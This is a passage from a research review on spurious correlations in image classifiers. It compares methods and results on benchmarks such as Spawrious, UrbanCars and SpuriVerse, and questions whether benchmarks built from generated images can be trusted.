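| DFR | background labels for the images used to retrain the last layer |
| Chang and colleagues | a mask of the dog in every image |
| AutoBackSwap | 400 images with a 16 × 16 grid of dog and background labels |
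| SupER | the word "dog" and CLIP |
| Cropping | the word "dog" and OWLv2 |

AutoBackSwap's 400 images are 1.6% of a Spawrious training set. Roder and Schweighofer also used 400 on Spurious Vehicles, about a fifth of the images available for training and validation. One person took just over four hours to label 287 Waterbirds images by hand, so 400 would take about six hours.

Roder and Schweighofer produced the dog and vehicle masks with SAM3, then reduced them to coarse grids to imitate hand-drawn labels. They say that training a detector makes no sense if good masks are already available for every image. It is more useful for industrial or scientific images, on which a general model like SAM3 may work badly. On Spurious Vehicles, replacing the trained detector with full masks raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 90.1%, which is within the variation between runs.

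AFR is the only method in the table that needs no extra information, and it did worse than ERM on every split. The methods that separate the object also depend on knowing that the object's surroundings are the problem, a requirement the table doesn't include. If all the bulldogs in the training set wore red collars, AutoBackSwap would cut out the collar with the dog and paste both onto every new background. The classifier could then rely on the collar as much as before.

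### Do generated backgrounds help more on a generated test?

AutoBackSwap reuses backgrounds from the training images, and in Spawrious the same generator made both the training and test images. The classifier is therefore trained on bulldogs in the same kind of snow that appears in the test. With ERM, the training images contain the same snow, but only behind other breeds. Real snow would vary more, so the accuracy of a classifier trained with AutoBackSwap could be lower on photographs.

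Methods that generate new backgrounds could gain a further advantage. Yadav and colleagues, who repaint the surroundings of each training object with FLUX.1-Fill, train the network to give two versions of the same object similar features. If z and z⁺ are the features of the two versions, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) ],

where sim measures similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum covers all the other images in the batch. Features that describe the background don't help to match the two versions, so the network has a reason to drop them. In the last stage they apply GroupDRO to groups defined by class and prompt. The generator has by then supplied images for combinations that were rare or missing, so GroupDRO has something to weight.

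They report no results on Spawrious in their main comparison, but they did test on MetaShift and NICO++, two collections of real photographs:

| Method | MetaShift, worst group | NICO++, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Repainted backgrounds, then GroupDRO | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The improvement on real photographs means that training on generated backgrounds can help even when the test images aren't generated. The benefit could still be larger on Spurious Vehicles for reasons unrelated to context, because FLUX.1-Fill, which repainted the training images, belongs to the same family as FLUX.1-schnell, which produced the benchmark. The two models may render roads, light and shadows in similar ways.

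Experiments on this question are hard to find, but one would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could repaint the backgrounds of Spawrious training images twice with the same prompts, once using Stable Diffusion v1.4 and once using an unrelated generator. If the Stable Diffusion version led to higher accuracy on Spawrious but not on real photographs of the same breeds, the shared generator would be the likely cause.

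The prompts can also give a method an unfair advantage. A researcher who knows that snow appears only in the O2O-Medium test could include "snow" in the list of new backgrounds. To keep the comparison fair, researchers would have to choose the prompts before looking at the test settings.

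## Do models pretrained on very large datasets avoid the problem?

It depends on how researchers use them. Some large pretrained models identify the dog breeds in Spawrious well when prompted for the breed directly. But a classifier trained on features from one of these models, using a Spawrious training set, can still learn to rely on the background.

Let φ(x) be the features that a pretrained model computes for an image x. To train a classifier on them, researchers usually freeze the model and learn a vector w_k and a number b_k for each breed k from the benchmark's training images. The classifier then picks the breed with the highest value of

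w_k · φ(x) + b_k.

Zero-shot classification needs no training images from the benchmark. CLIP has a text encoder ψ as well as an image encoder, and its developers trained the two together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a dog, a program writes a short text t_k for each breed, such as "a photo of a corgi", and picks the breed with the highest value of

cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)).

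The two rules differ mainly in where the vector for each breed comes from. In O2O-Easy, every desert picture in the training set shows a bulldog, so the learned vector for "bulldog" can include desert features. The text vector for "bulldog" comes from captions on the web, and no Spawrious image affects it. A zero-shot model may still associate breeds with places, but only because of its pretraining data, so its score can't show whether it would learn to rely on a correlation in a training set.

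In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) tried both uses with the same model, a ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. A classifier trained on the model's features for thousands of labelled dog images had an average accuracy of 71.0% on O2O-Hard and 50.6% on M2M-Hard. Zero-shot, without training on any of those images, the model scored 89.8% and 92.4%, so its features clearly contained enough information to tell the breeds apart.

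### Training on frozen features

Most of the experiments by Rammohan and colleagues use DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels or captions. They froze each model and trained a logistic regression classifier on its features, without group labels. The small model has 21 million parameters and the giant one 1.1 billion. These are average accuracies on the tests with changed backgrounds:

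| Part of the image used | O2O-Hard, small | O2O-Hard, giant | M2M-Hard, small | M2M-Hard, giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 80.5% | 87.8% | 66.6% | 79.7% |
| Centre crop | 80.2% | 72.6% | 68.4% | 61.4% |
| Crops chosen by the small model | 91.0% | 89.2% | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Crops chosen by the giant model | 86.3% | 83.1% | 74.7% | 80.6% |

On whole images, the giant model did better than the small DINOv2 model on both splits. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.7% on O2O-Hard and 52.4% on M2M-Hard, where the small model reached 25.0%. The giant model's scores are only slightly better than the 71.7% and 51.3% that Roder and Schweighofer got with ERM from a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, a much smaller dataset. Lynch and colleagues had found that a vision transformer with more pretraining than their ResNets did no better on Spawrious, though they retrained the whole network.

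The order reverses with centre crops, where the small model beat the giant one by about 7 points on both splits. Cropping to the centre hardly changed the small model's accuracy but lowered the giant model's by 15 to 18 points. The crops may cut off parts of the dog while keeping some of the background, but Rammohan and colleagues don't explain why this would hurt the larger model more. The result doesn't show that small models have better features in general, since the small model's advantage disappears on whole images.

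How the classifier is fitted also matters a good deal. When Rammohan and colleagues applied DFR, which balances the groups, to the giant model's features, worst-group accuracy on M2M-Hard was 73.9%, about 21 points above plain logistic regression. The gain probably came from one or more of the other steps in their version of DFR, which also rescales the features, uses a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and averages 20 classifiers. Balancing can't explain it, because the many-to-many groups are already equal in size. So a classifier trained on frozen features doesn't have to rely on the background as heavily as the plain logistic regression did.

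### Choosing where to look

Rammohan and colleagues propose A², a method that uses one model to find the object and another to describe it. A vision transformer combines information from an image's patches in a summary token, and the weight given to each patch is called attention. Each attention head in a layer computes its own weights. A² averages the last layer's weights over its heads to produce a map a(p) with a value for each pixel p.

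The program then finds the 64 × 64 square c with the highest total attention,

Σ a(p), summed over the pixels p in c,

followed by the best 32 × 32 square that doesn't overlap it. Together they cover about a tenth of a Spawrious image. The program enlarges both squares to 224 × 224, computes features for each, and trains logistic regression on the combined features.

When the small model both chose the crops and computed the features, worst-group accuracy rose from 71.7% to 80.2% on O2O-Hard and from 25.0% to 58.1% on M2M-Hard. When the small model chose the crops and the giant one computed the features, the scores were 79.9% and 64.6%, close to AutoBackSwap's 81.4% and 64.3%, although A² needs no masks.

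A² removes background and also magnifies the dog, and both changes contribute to the improvement. When Rammohan and colleagues enlarged whole images to 518 × 518, which adds no detail and removes no background, the small model's average accuracy rose by 5.7 points on O2O-Hard and 6.0 on M2M-Hard, compared with 10.5 and 15.8 points for A². Magnification could therefore account for around half of A²'s gain on O2O-Hard and over a third on M2M-Hard.

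Another experiment gives better evidence about the background. It used between one and four crops of 64 × 64, all magnified equally, with the small model in both roles. As the crops' share of the image grew from 8% to 33%, accuracy on O2O-Hard fell from 91.5% to 86.0%, but accuracy on a set of real animal photographs rose slightly, from 83.1% to 85.0%. So extra crops aren't harmful in themselves, and accuracy on Spawrious most likely dropped because they contain more of the misleading background.

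### Why the small model chose better crops

Rammohan and colleagues measured how much of each model's attention fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The small DINOv2 model scored 82.0% on Waterbirds and 74.5% on ImageNet, while the giant one scored 60.8% and 67.6%. They found broadly the same trend in four other families of self-supervised models, but not in OpenCLIP. Small size alone isn't enough, since a small transformer trained on ImageNet labels put only 39.4% of its attention on the birds.

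There were no boxes for Spawrious, but its accuracies fit the same pattern. With the giant model computing the features, accuracy on O2O-Hard fell from 89.2% to 87.9%, 84.6% and 83.1% as the model used to choose the crops got larger.

The proposed explanation is that large models locate objects well in their middle layers but less well in later ones. The DINOv2 models have register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the image and can hold information about the picture as a whole. In the giant model, the share of attention on these tokens grew from 41% at layer 32 to 55% at layer 40, the last. Over the same layers, the share on the box around the bird fell by 13 percentage points. The small model showed no such change.

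The timing is consistent with the registers causing the problem but doesn't prove that they do. The gap between small and giant models is even wider in versions of DINOv2 without registers, where certain background patches attract attention instead. The claim about late layers has more support, because Rammohan and colleagues tested it by taking the giant model's attention map from an earlier layer, chosen using ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy rose by 2.9 points on O2O-Hard and 6.1 on M2M-Hard. The giant model's crops were then 3.2 points better than the small model's on M2M-Hard, but still 3.7 points worse on O2O-Hard.

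None of this explains the centre-crop result, since a centre crop doesn't depend on attention.

### Asking for the breed directly

Roder and Schweighofer tested three large models on Spawrious without training them on it. OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, a version of CLIP, compared each image with the names of the four breeds. They prompted Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model that takes images and text and reasons in writing before it answers, with a list of the breeds and an instruction to ignore the background. SAM 3, the segmentation model, outlined whatever matched each breed name, and they took the name with the largest outlined area as its answer. The table gives worst-group accuracies, with AutoBackSwap for comparison.

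| Test | CLIP | Qwen3-VL-Thinking | SAM 3 | AutoBackSwap (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2O-Easy | 79.6% | 72.8% | 59.9% | 88.9% |
| O2O-Medium | 90.3% | 85.7% | 51.4% | 72.5% |
| O2O-Hard | 79.6% | 73.4% | 59.9% | 81.4% |
| M2M-Easy | 92.4% | 85.7% | 59.7% | 92.6% |
| M2M-Medium | 87.2% | 81.8% | 51.2% | 78.0% |
| M2M-Hard | 79.9% | 73.8% | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| Mean | 84.8% | 78.9% | 57.7% | 79.6% |

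CLIP outperformed every trained method in the study on O2O-Medium, M2M-Medium and M2M-Hard. Its average accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.0% across the six tests. The smaller OpenCLIP model that Rammohan and colleagues tested had similar worst-group accuracies, 82.0% on O2O-Hard and 82.1% on M2M-Hard, so the result doesn't depend on one team's setup.

The Qwen3-VL-Thinking scores are harder to interpret because the prompt tells the model to ignore the background. Roder and Schweighofer found this instruction crucial for good results, but they give no Spawrious scores without it. A user would have to know that the background was misleading before adding the instruction. SAM 3's low scores probably have little to do with backgrounds, since it finds nearly every dog when the prompt is "dog". If it outlines the same dog for both "corgi" and "dachshund", the predicted breed can depend on a few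 pixels at the edge.

Only the test images matter for these models, so the names "Easy" and "Hard", which describe how a training set relates to a test set, mean little here. CLIP scored just under 80% on O2O-Easy, O2O-Hard and M2M-Hard, and at least 87% on the other three tests. Qwen3-VL-Thinking also scored lower on the same three tests than on the others. Only these three tests include dachshunds in snow and corgis in the jungle, so one of these two groups is probably the worst for both models.

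A correlation in the Spawrious training data can't be the cause. Stable Diffusion may have drawn those dogs less clearly, or the models may associate snow or jungle with another breed. A result from Rammohan and colleagues favours the first explanation. When they gave OpenCLIP a single 128 × 128 crop, about a third of the image, chosen by the small DINOv2 model, worst-group accuracy rose by only about 3 points on O2O-Hard and M2M-Hard, to around 85%. This isn't conclusive, because some background remains in the crop.

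### Are the zero-shot scores too good?

Roder and Schweighofer suggest that the scores are high because dogs are common in the data used to pretrain large models and because these breeds have no strong link with these backgrounds. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested on Spawrious.

There is good evidence for the general idea that links in web data affect zero-shot accuracy. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often pairs of words appear together in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images from the web. To allow for some words being more common than others, they used pointwise mutual information,

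PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where p(a) and p(b) are the frequencies of the two words and p(a, b) is the frequency of the pair. The value is zero if the words appear together as often as they would by chance.

They then generated 200,000 images with the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. Its accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. A much larger model reduced the gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

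Accuracy on unusual pairs might also be lower because the generator drew them badly. But Qu and Xie found a 10-point gap when they pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs, leaving the main object unchanged. So zero-shot CLIP does depend on context, and its pretraining data determine which contexts help or harm it.

Researchers could test this explanation for Spawrious by calculating the PMI of each breed with each of the six backgrounds and comparing the 24 values with CLIP's accuracy on the 24 groups. If "dachshund" and "snow" rarely appear together and CLIP often misclassifies dachshunds in snow, the rarity of the pairing would be a likely cause of the errors. If the values are all similar, Roder and Schweighofer's explanation would be more plausible, and differences between groups would more likely come from the generated images.

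Real photographs have produced a similar ambiguity. The CounterAnimals benchmark divides animal photographs into easy and hard sets, with the hard set meant to show unusual backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticises this division because it is based on CLIP's accuracy, which isn't enough to show that the background causes the lower accuracy on the hard set. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that CLIP models still did worse on the hard set after the background was replaced with grey, so at least some of those animals must be harder to recognise whatever the background.

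A more specific concern about Spawrious is that Stable Diffusion and the CLIP model tested by Roder and Schweighofer both learned from LAION data. Suppose many web pictures captioned "labrador" show golden retrievers. Stable Diffusion might then draw a golden retriever when asked for a labrador, and CLIP might call it a labrador, which would count as correct because the label comes from the prompt. Even without such mistakes, Stable Diffusion may draw the kind of corgi that CLIP most easily recognizes.

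Nobody appears to have tested this on Spawrious. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) offers indirect support from image search, where models that match text with images ranked generated pictures above real ones that were at least as relevant. But this preference appeared in models trained on different data, so generated images may suit such models even when they don't share training data with the generator. Comparing CLIP's accuracy on Spawrious with its accuracy on photographs of the same breeds in the same settings would measure the advantage. Repeating the comparison with images from a generator trained on other data would help identify the cause.

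CLIP can also do well on real photographs. Rammohan and colleagues tested OpenCLIP on pictures of cats and dogs from MetaShift. In the training set, every cat was indoors and every dog was outdoors, and the test set reversed this. OpenCLIP's zero-shot worst-group accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 76.8% for a classifier trained on the giant DINOv2 model's features. However, telling cats from dogs is easier than telling breeds apart, and OpenCLIP did worse than the DINOv2 classifier on a harder set of MetaShift photographs with eight kinds of animal. Its worst-class accuracy there was 58.8%, compared with 75.9% for the DINOv2 classifier.

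## What changes when the context is a co-occurring object?

Every picture has a background, and a dog in the desert can't also be in the jungle, but a co-occurring object can be missing. A benchmark in which dogs usually appear beside a bench also needs images of dogs without one, so the image generator has to leave the bench out.

Generators often add objects that usually appear together. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2023) report in *ASPIRE* that Stable Diffusion draws dogs most of the time for the prompt "picture of a dog sled", and often still does when the prompt adds "without a dog", though they give no exact rate. Part of the problem is that image generators handle negation badly, and here both the class name and the request to leave the dog out contain the word "dog". Most dog sleds in ImageNet also appear with dogs, and classifiers trained on it fail to recognize sleds without them.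 The generator is therefore especially bad at producing the images needed to expose this failure.

An object's absence is also harder to check than its presence. Lynch and colleagues kept a Spawrious image if its caption mentioned a dog, which is reasonable evidence that the dog is there. A caption that doesn't mention a bench is much weaker evidence that there is no bench, since short captions leave most things out.

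Ghosh and colleagues avoid the problem by erasing the object. GPT-4 lists the objects in a photograph's caption, Grounding DINO and SAM outline them, and an infilling model paints over one at a time. If an ImageNet-style classifier then misclassifies the picture, they treat the erased object as a likely spurious cue. They use the edited pictures with Textual Inversion so that Stable Diffusion can generate, for example, a sled without dogs. *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023) also describes removing objects, such as people, from photographs to test models that match images with sentences. Erasing gives direct control over what is missing, but the infilling can leave artifacts that may themselves cause a classifier to fail. Erasing an irrelevant object of the same size would be a useful control.

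### UrbanCars and two cues at once

Pasting objects into an image avoids unwanted extras, because the builders choose each object. Li, Evtimov and colleagues made UrbanCars this way in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Each image has a car in the centre, an outdoor scene behind it and another object on the right. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fireplugs and stop signs. Country cars usually appear in scenes such as forest or field roads, with objects such as cows or horses.

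Two types of car, two types of background and two types of object give eight groups. In training, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object. The two cues are independent once the type of car is fixed, so the training images of each type divide as follows:

| Background | Object | Share of each car type |
|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% |
| misleading | matches | 4.75% |
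| matches | misleading | 4.75% |
| misleading | misleading | 0.25% |

The validation and test sets are balanced. Every image contains a co-occurring object, so the test shows what happens when that object is misleading, but not when it is absent.

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right. Adding the object as a second cue wouldn't improve this. Both cues would be right on 90.25% of the images, and guessing when they disagreed would add 4.75%, for the same total of 95%. But when the cues agree, they are right 99.7% of the time, so it makes sense for a network to rely on them together.

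Li and colleagues measure the drop from in-distribution accuracy when the background, the object or both are misleading. They prefer this to worst-group accuracy, which mainly reflects the groups where both cues mislead. These are results for a ResNet50, with the drops in percentage points:

| Training | In-distribution accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
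| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |

With ERM, the two separate drops add up to 26.5 points, but the drop is 69.2 points when both cues mislead. When only one cue misleads, the other still points to the right answer and partly compensates. A test that changes only the background can therefore understate how much a network relies on context if another cue remains intact.

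Such a test can also make a method look better than it is. GroupDRO with background labels cut the background drop from 15.3 points to 4.2, which would count as a success on a benchmark like Waterbirds, but the object drop more than doubled. Balancing the backgrounds leaves the object as predictive as before, so the network can use it instead. GroupDRO did much better with both sets of labels, but providing them requires knowing about both cues.

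JTT, which trains without such labels, had a related problem because networks learn the two cues at different times. After one pass through the training data, the ERM network's answers matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%, where 50% would mean no relation. After a second pass, both were around 71%. When JTT used the errors from the first pass, the background drop fell to 8.1 points but the object drop rose to 13.3. With errors from the second pass, the background drop rose to 23.3 and the object drop fell to 5.3.

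Roder and Schweighofer found that CutMix, Mixup and colour changes together greatly lowered accuracy on Spawrious, but it is an open question which of them was responsible. On UrbanCars, CutMix alone nearly tripled the background drop, while Mixup reduced it slightly, to 12.6 points. This makes CutMix a more likely cause than Mixup on Spawrious, although the two datasets differ in many ways.

Li and colleagues' method trains a separate last layer for each kind of change, such as swapped backgrounds or objects, and combines the layers' outputs. It reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. An accurate mask of the car would also remove both cues, because the other object is separate from the car. Masking would be harder when the two are attached, as with a dog harnessed to a sled.

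### Tracing errors on real questions to a cue

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. Their training data is too large for anyone to label every possible cue, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from mistakes. They gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and narrowed down its errors:

| Step | Questions remaining |
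|---|---|
| All questions | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answers incorrectly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o, asked about the error, attributes it to a spurious cue | 1,717 |
| Human annotators agree | 194 |
| Generated images support the explanation | 124 |

For example, a model might see someone holding an umbrella and answer that it is raining, even though the sun is out. To test for this error, GPT-4o writes two descriptions of a sunny scene, one with an umbrella and one without. Stable Diffusion Ultra generates ten images from each, and people check that the images match the descriptions. The correct answer is "sunny" for all 20, so a model that does worse on the umbrella images is probably being misled by the umbrella.

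Yang and colleagues generated 194 × 2 × 10 = 3,880 images for 194 questions and put the cost at $310.40, or 8 cents per image. They kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 correlations. Each includes the original question and the ten generated images that contain the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. About a third of the correlations involve co-occurring objects, such as ski poles that make a walking person seem to be skiing.

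With ten images, the 30-point threshold is a difference of only three correct answers, which can occur by chance. If a cue has no effect and a model is right half the time, the model would still pass the threshold about 13% of the time. With three independent models like this, at least one would pass about 34% of the time. The chance is lower for more accurate models, and 64% of the candidates passed, so many of the cues must be real. But some of the 124 may not be, and repeating the test with new images would help to identify them.

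Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. On the 124 original questions, the best score in the June 2025 preprint was 37.9%, shared by Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-32B and slightly below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. In the published version, the best score was 35.0%, from Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-3.2-11B's score fell to 25.3%. On the generated images, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51% in the preprint and 50% in the published version. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the 15 models scored between 64% and 85% in the preprint.

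Scores below guessing are less surprising because the questions were chosen from those GPT-4o had already got wrong, and other models probably make many of the same mistakes. GPT-4o itself scored 17.3% rather than zero in the published version, presumably because its answers vary between runs. The gap of 30 points or more between cue questions and ordinary ones doesn't measure the effect of the cue, since the ordinary questions are about different things. The generated images without the cue would be a fairer comparison, but the main results don't include them.

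Yang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9% by telling it to describe possible spurious features and answer without using them. Fine-tuning helped more. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on generated images for some of the correlations and tested it on others, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

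They suggest that models rely on shortcuts for some of their accuracy on ordinary questions. The fine-tuned model may also have overcorrected. Every training image contained a cue for a wrong answer, so the model could learn to reject whichever answer the most obvious cue suggested, even when that answer was right. Adding ordinary questions to the training set reduced the drop in accuracy, and the model then scored 74.5% on ordinary questions and 64.8% on the original cue questions.

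*SpurLens* (2025) starts from suggested cues instead of errors. GPT-4 proposes 32 features that might accompany each of 79 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The method then reports the feature with the largest gap in a model's ability to detect the object. Picking the largest of 32 gaps tends to exaggerate the effect unless researchers measure it again on new images.

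### Do cues transfer between classifiers?

Another way to test a trained classifier is to show it the cue without the object. Spurious ImageNet contains 75 such images for each of 100 ImageNet classes, including images of flowers that a classifier may label "hummingbird" although there is no bird. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that many of these images mislead some classifiers but not others. They wanted a generator whose images could mislead all the classifiers.

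For each of six classes, they chose six images that misled all four classifiers, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on them, and generated 75 new images. The table gives the share of images that each classifier assigned to the absent class, first for Spurious ImageNet and then for the generated images.

| Classifier | Hummingbird (flower) | Gondola (building) | Koala (tree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, first version | 60.0% → 90.7% | 49.3% → 100% | 48.0% → 52.0% |
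| ResNet50, second version | 37.3% → 60.0% | 73.3% → 100% | 50.7% → 56.0% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 93.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 100% | 48.0% → 66.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.3% → 98.0% | 50.7% → 100% | 38.7% → 78.7% |

The original flower images misled the vision transformer only 33% of the time, compared with 93% for the adversarially trained ResNet50, which had learned to resist small deliberate changes to an image. So a cue that misleads one classifier may be a poor test of another. The generated images misled the four classifiers much more consistently, but those classifiers were also used to select the examples for fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that the images would mislead a different classifier.

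The method adds a term to the usual fine-tuning loss:

κ · cos(ψ(x), ψ(x′)).

x is one of the chosen images, x′ is an ordinary generated image, such as a normal flower, ψ gives the features that the adversarially trained network uses for the class, and κ is a weight. The term is meant to separate misleading flowers from ordinary ones. As printed, both images are fixed before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how the term could affect the generator. Its results are also uneven. The average misclassification rate was 91.2% without the term, and 83.6%, 93.8% and 88.3% with κ set to 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Most of the improvement over standard fine-tuning, which reached 69.1%, came from also training the text encoder.

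The more serious problem for a benchmark with controlled context is that the cues often stopped misleading classifiers in new scenes. MaungMaung and colleagues asked the generator for the misleading flower on a beach, on Mount Fuji, in a garden and in a market. The images that still misled all the classifiers had blurred backgrounds, while those with a clearly visible new scene misled one classifier or none. The generator therefore can't yet vary the cue and the background separately.

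### Testing for a cue and training with one

SpuriVerse and Spurious ImageNet can show that a finished model is sensitive to a cue, but not how strongly the cue and the class had to be correlated for the model to learn it, because nobody set that correlation. Measuring this requires training models on data with a chosen *correlation rate*, which *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of a class that belongs to its majority group. UrbanCars provides such data using pasted photographs, and Spawrious does so using generated backgrounds.

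A brief search turned up no generated dataset that does the same with co-occurring objects. The nearest examples each lack something:

- MetaShift ties classes to objects, but uses real photographs. In the version described in *Discover and Cure* (2023), the training set has 611 cats with sofas or beds and 512 dogs with benches or bikes. The test shows both animals with shelves, which takes the familiar cue away instead of reversing it.
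- *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts in Real and AI-Generated Image Classification* (2023) describes generated training images for 75 kinds of object, with 100 of each. The prompts are COCO captions, so the companions are whatever the captions happen to mention.
- Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, generate missing combinations for MetaShift, such as dogs with beds. This raised worst-group accuracy from 62.2% to 75.3%, but they use generation to weaken a correlation, not to set one.

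Yang and colleagues varied the share of SpuriVerse correlations in a fine-tuning set from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, accuracy improved on unseen cue questions and fell on ordinary ones. The experiment came close to controlling how often one object appeared with one class, but it varied the frequency of misleading cues in general.

Researchers could build the missing dataset from Spawrious by using an infilling model to add an object, such as a traffic cone, beside some of the dogs, choosing how often it appears with each breed. Few photographs of dogs include traffic cones, so the generator would be unlikely to add them unprompted. Researchers could also directly compare images of the same dog with and without the cone, which Spawrious doesn't let them do for backgrounds.

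## How far can these scores be trusted?

A drop in accuracy on Spawrious is good evidence that a model relies on the background only if each picture shows the intended breed and setting, and each breed looks the same in every setting. The caption filter that Lynch and colleagues used can't confirm either condition. It would accept a bulldog that looks like a boxer, or a "snow" picture without snow.

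### Do the pictures match their labels?

Most of the images probably show the breed they are labelled with. Lynch and colleagues report in-distribution accuracy of 98–99%, and the training sets of the three many-to-many splits together contain all 24 combinations of breed and background. In those splits, the background doesn't help distinguish bulldogs from dachshunds or labradors from corgis, so a network can reach 98% only if the generator drew the two breeds in each pair differently almost every time. One group could still be much less accurate than the average. If accuracy were 98% overall and all the errors fell in one of the eight groups, that group's accuracy would be 84%.

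This reasoning doesn't cover confusion across the pairs, such as a "bulldog" in the snow that looks like a labrador, because no single training set shows both pairs on the same background. It also doesn't cover consistent mistakes. If Stable Diffusion always drew French bulldogs for "bulldog", a network would learn to call them bulldogs without losing accuracy.

Roder and Schweighofer looked at the few images in which SAM3 found no dog. Most showed a tiny dog in the distance, hard to make out for anyone who didn't expect one.

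Researchers could check the breeds and places directly by showing people a sample of the pictures without labels and asking them to name both. If people found no mistakes in 100 pictures from one of the 24 groups, that group's error rate would very likely be below about 3%. Checking 100 pictures from every group would take a little over three hours at five seconds a picture. This seems worth doing, since about one in nine images failed when people checked the D3S dataset.

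### Does the setting change the dog?

A generator could also draw the right breed everywhere but make it look different in different places. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, found a related fault in small diffusion models they trained on handwritten digits in ten colours. One training set contained every pair of digit and colour equally often, a second contained every pair but unequally often, and a third lacked some pairs. They requested particular digits in particular colours and used classifiers to check the results.

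They made the requests in two ways. A joint request gives the model the digit and the colour together. A combined request adds up the model's separate responses to each. If s(x | c) is the direction in which the model changes a noisy image x to fit the condition c, the combined direction for a green 4 is

s(x | 4) + s(x | green) − s(x).

This works only if the model treats digit and colour as independent once the image is fixed:

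p(4, green | x) = p(4 | x) · p(green | x).

| Pairs in the training data | Joint request correct | Combined request correct | Departure from independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally often | 99.98% | 98.15% | 0.16 |
| All, unequally often | 99.98% | 86.10% | 0.30 |
| Some missing | 33.14% | 7.40% | 2.75 |

The last column would be zero if the equation held exactly. It didn't hold even for the first model, whose training data had no correlation between digit and colour.

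A Spawrious prompt is a joint request because it names both a breed and a place. Stable Diffusion's training images probably include all 24 combinations, though very unevenly, so the second row is the closest match and the labels are probably mostly right. The third row shows what can happen when combinations are missing. In a similar test on celebrity photographs, Gaudi and colleagues left smiling men out of the training data. When they requested smiling men from a standard model, only 2.5% of the pictures had both attributes.

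These accuracies cover only the attributes in the request. Gaudi and colleagues also asked a standard model for a 4 without naming a colour. The model's training data had digit-colour pairs in unequal numbers. The colours it produced had an entropy of 1.71 bits, about as much variety as three equally common colours would give. An even mix of all ten would have 3.32 bits. Spawrious prompts leave much more unspecified, including the dog's age, its coat length and whether it wears a collar. Stable Diffusion may fill in these details according to the place as well as the breed.

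CoInD, the proposed remedy, adds a training penalty on the difference between the joint and combined directions:

‖s(x | c₁, c₂) − s(x | c₁) − s(x | c₂) + s(x)‖².

With some pairs missing, the penalty raised the accuracy of combined requests from 7.40% to 52.38%, so almost half the images were still wrong. A workshop paper on the same method, *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (2025), treats the failure as a spurious correlation in the generator. The fault also matters when the images are used to train a classifier. According to Gaudi's *Compositionality in Diffusion Models*, unfaithful images from standard models often don't improve the classifier. But diffusion models don't always repeat the correlations in their data. At certain stages of training, they can produce new combinations of features, as Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues found in *Mitigating Shortcut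 Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*.

Now suppose a classifier ignores the background completely. It recognizes 98% of ordinary dachshunds but only half of those with unusually long coats. If 5% of the dachshunds in the jungle have long coats, its accuracy there is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 50% = 95.6%.

If 40% of the dachshunds in the snow have them, its accuracy on the snow images is 78.8%. A researcher would see a 17-point drop and could easily attribute it to the snowy background.

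A thicker coat in the snow could also become a misleading cue. If only labradors and corgis appear in the snow in training, the network may learn that thick coats mean labrador or corgi, and misclassify a bulldog in the snow because of its coat. The confusion matrix would look the same as if the network had relied on the snow. Pasting the dog onto another background wouldn't remove the thick coat.

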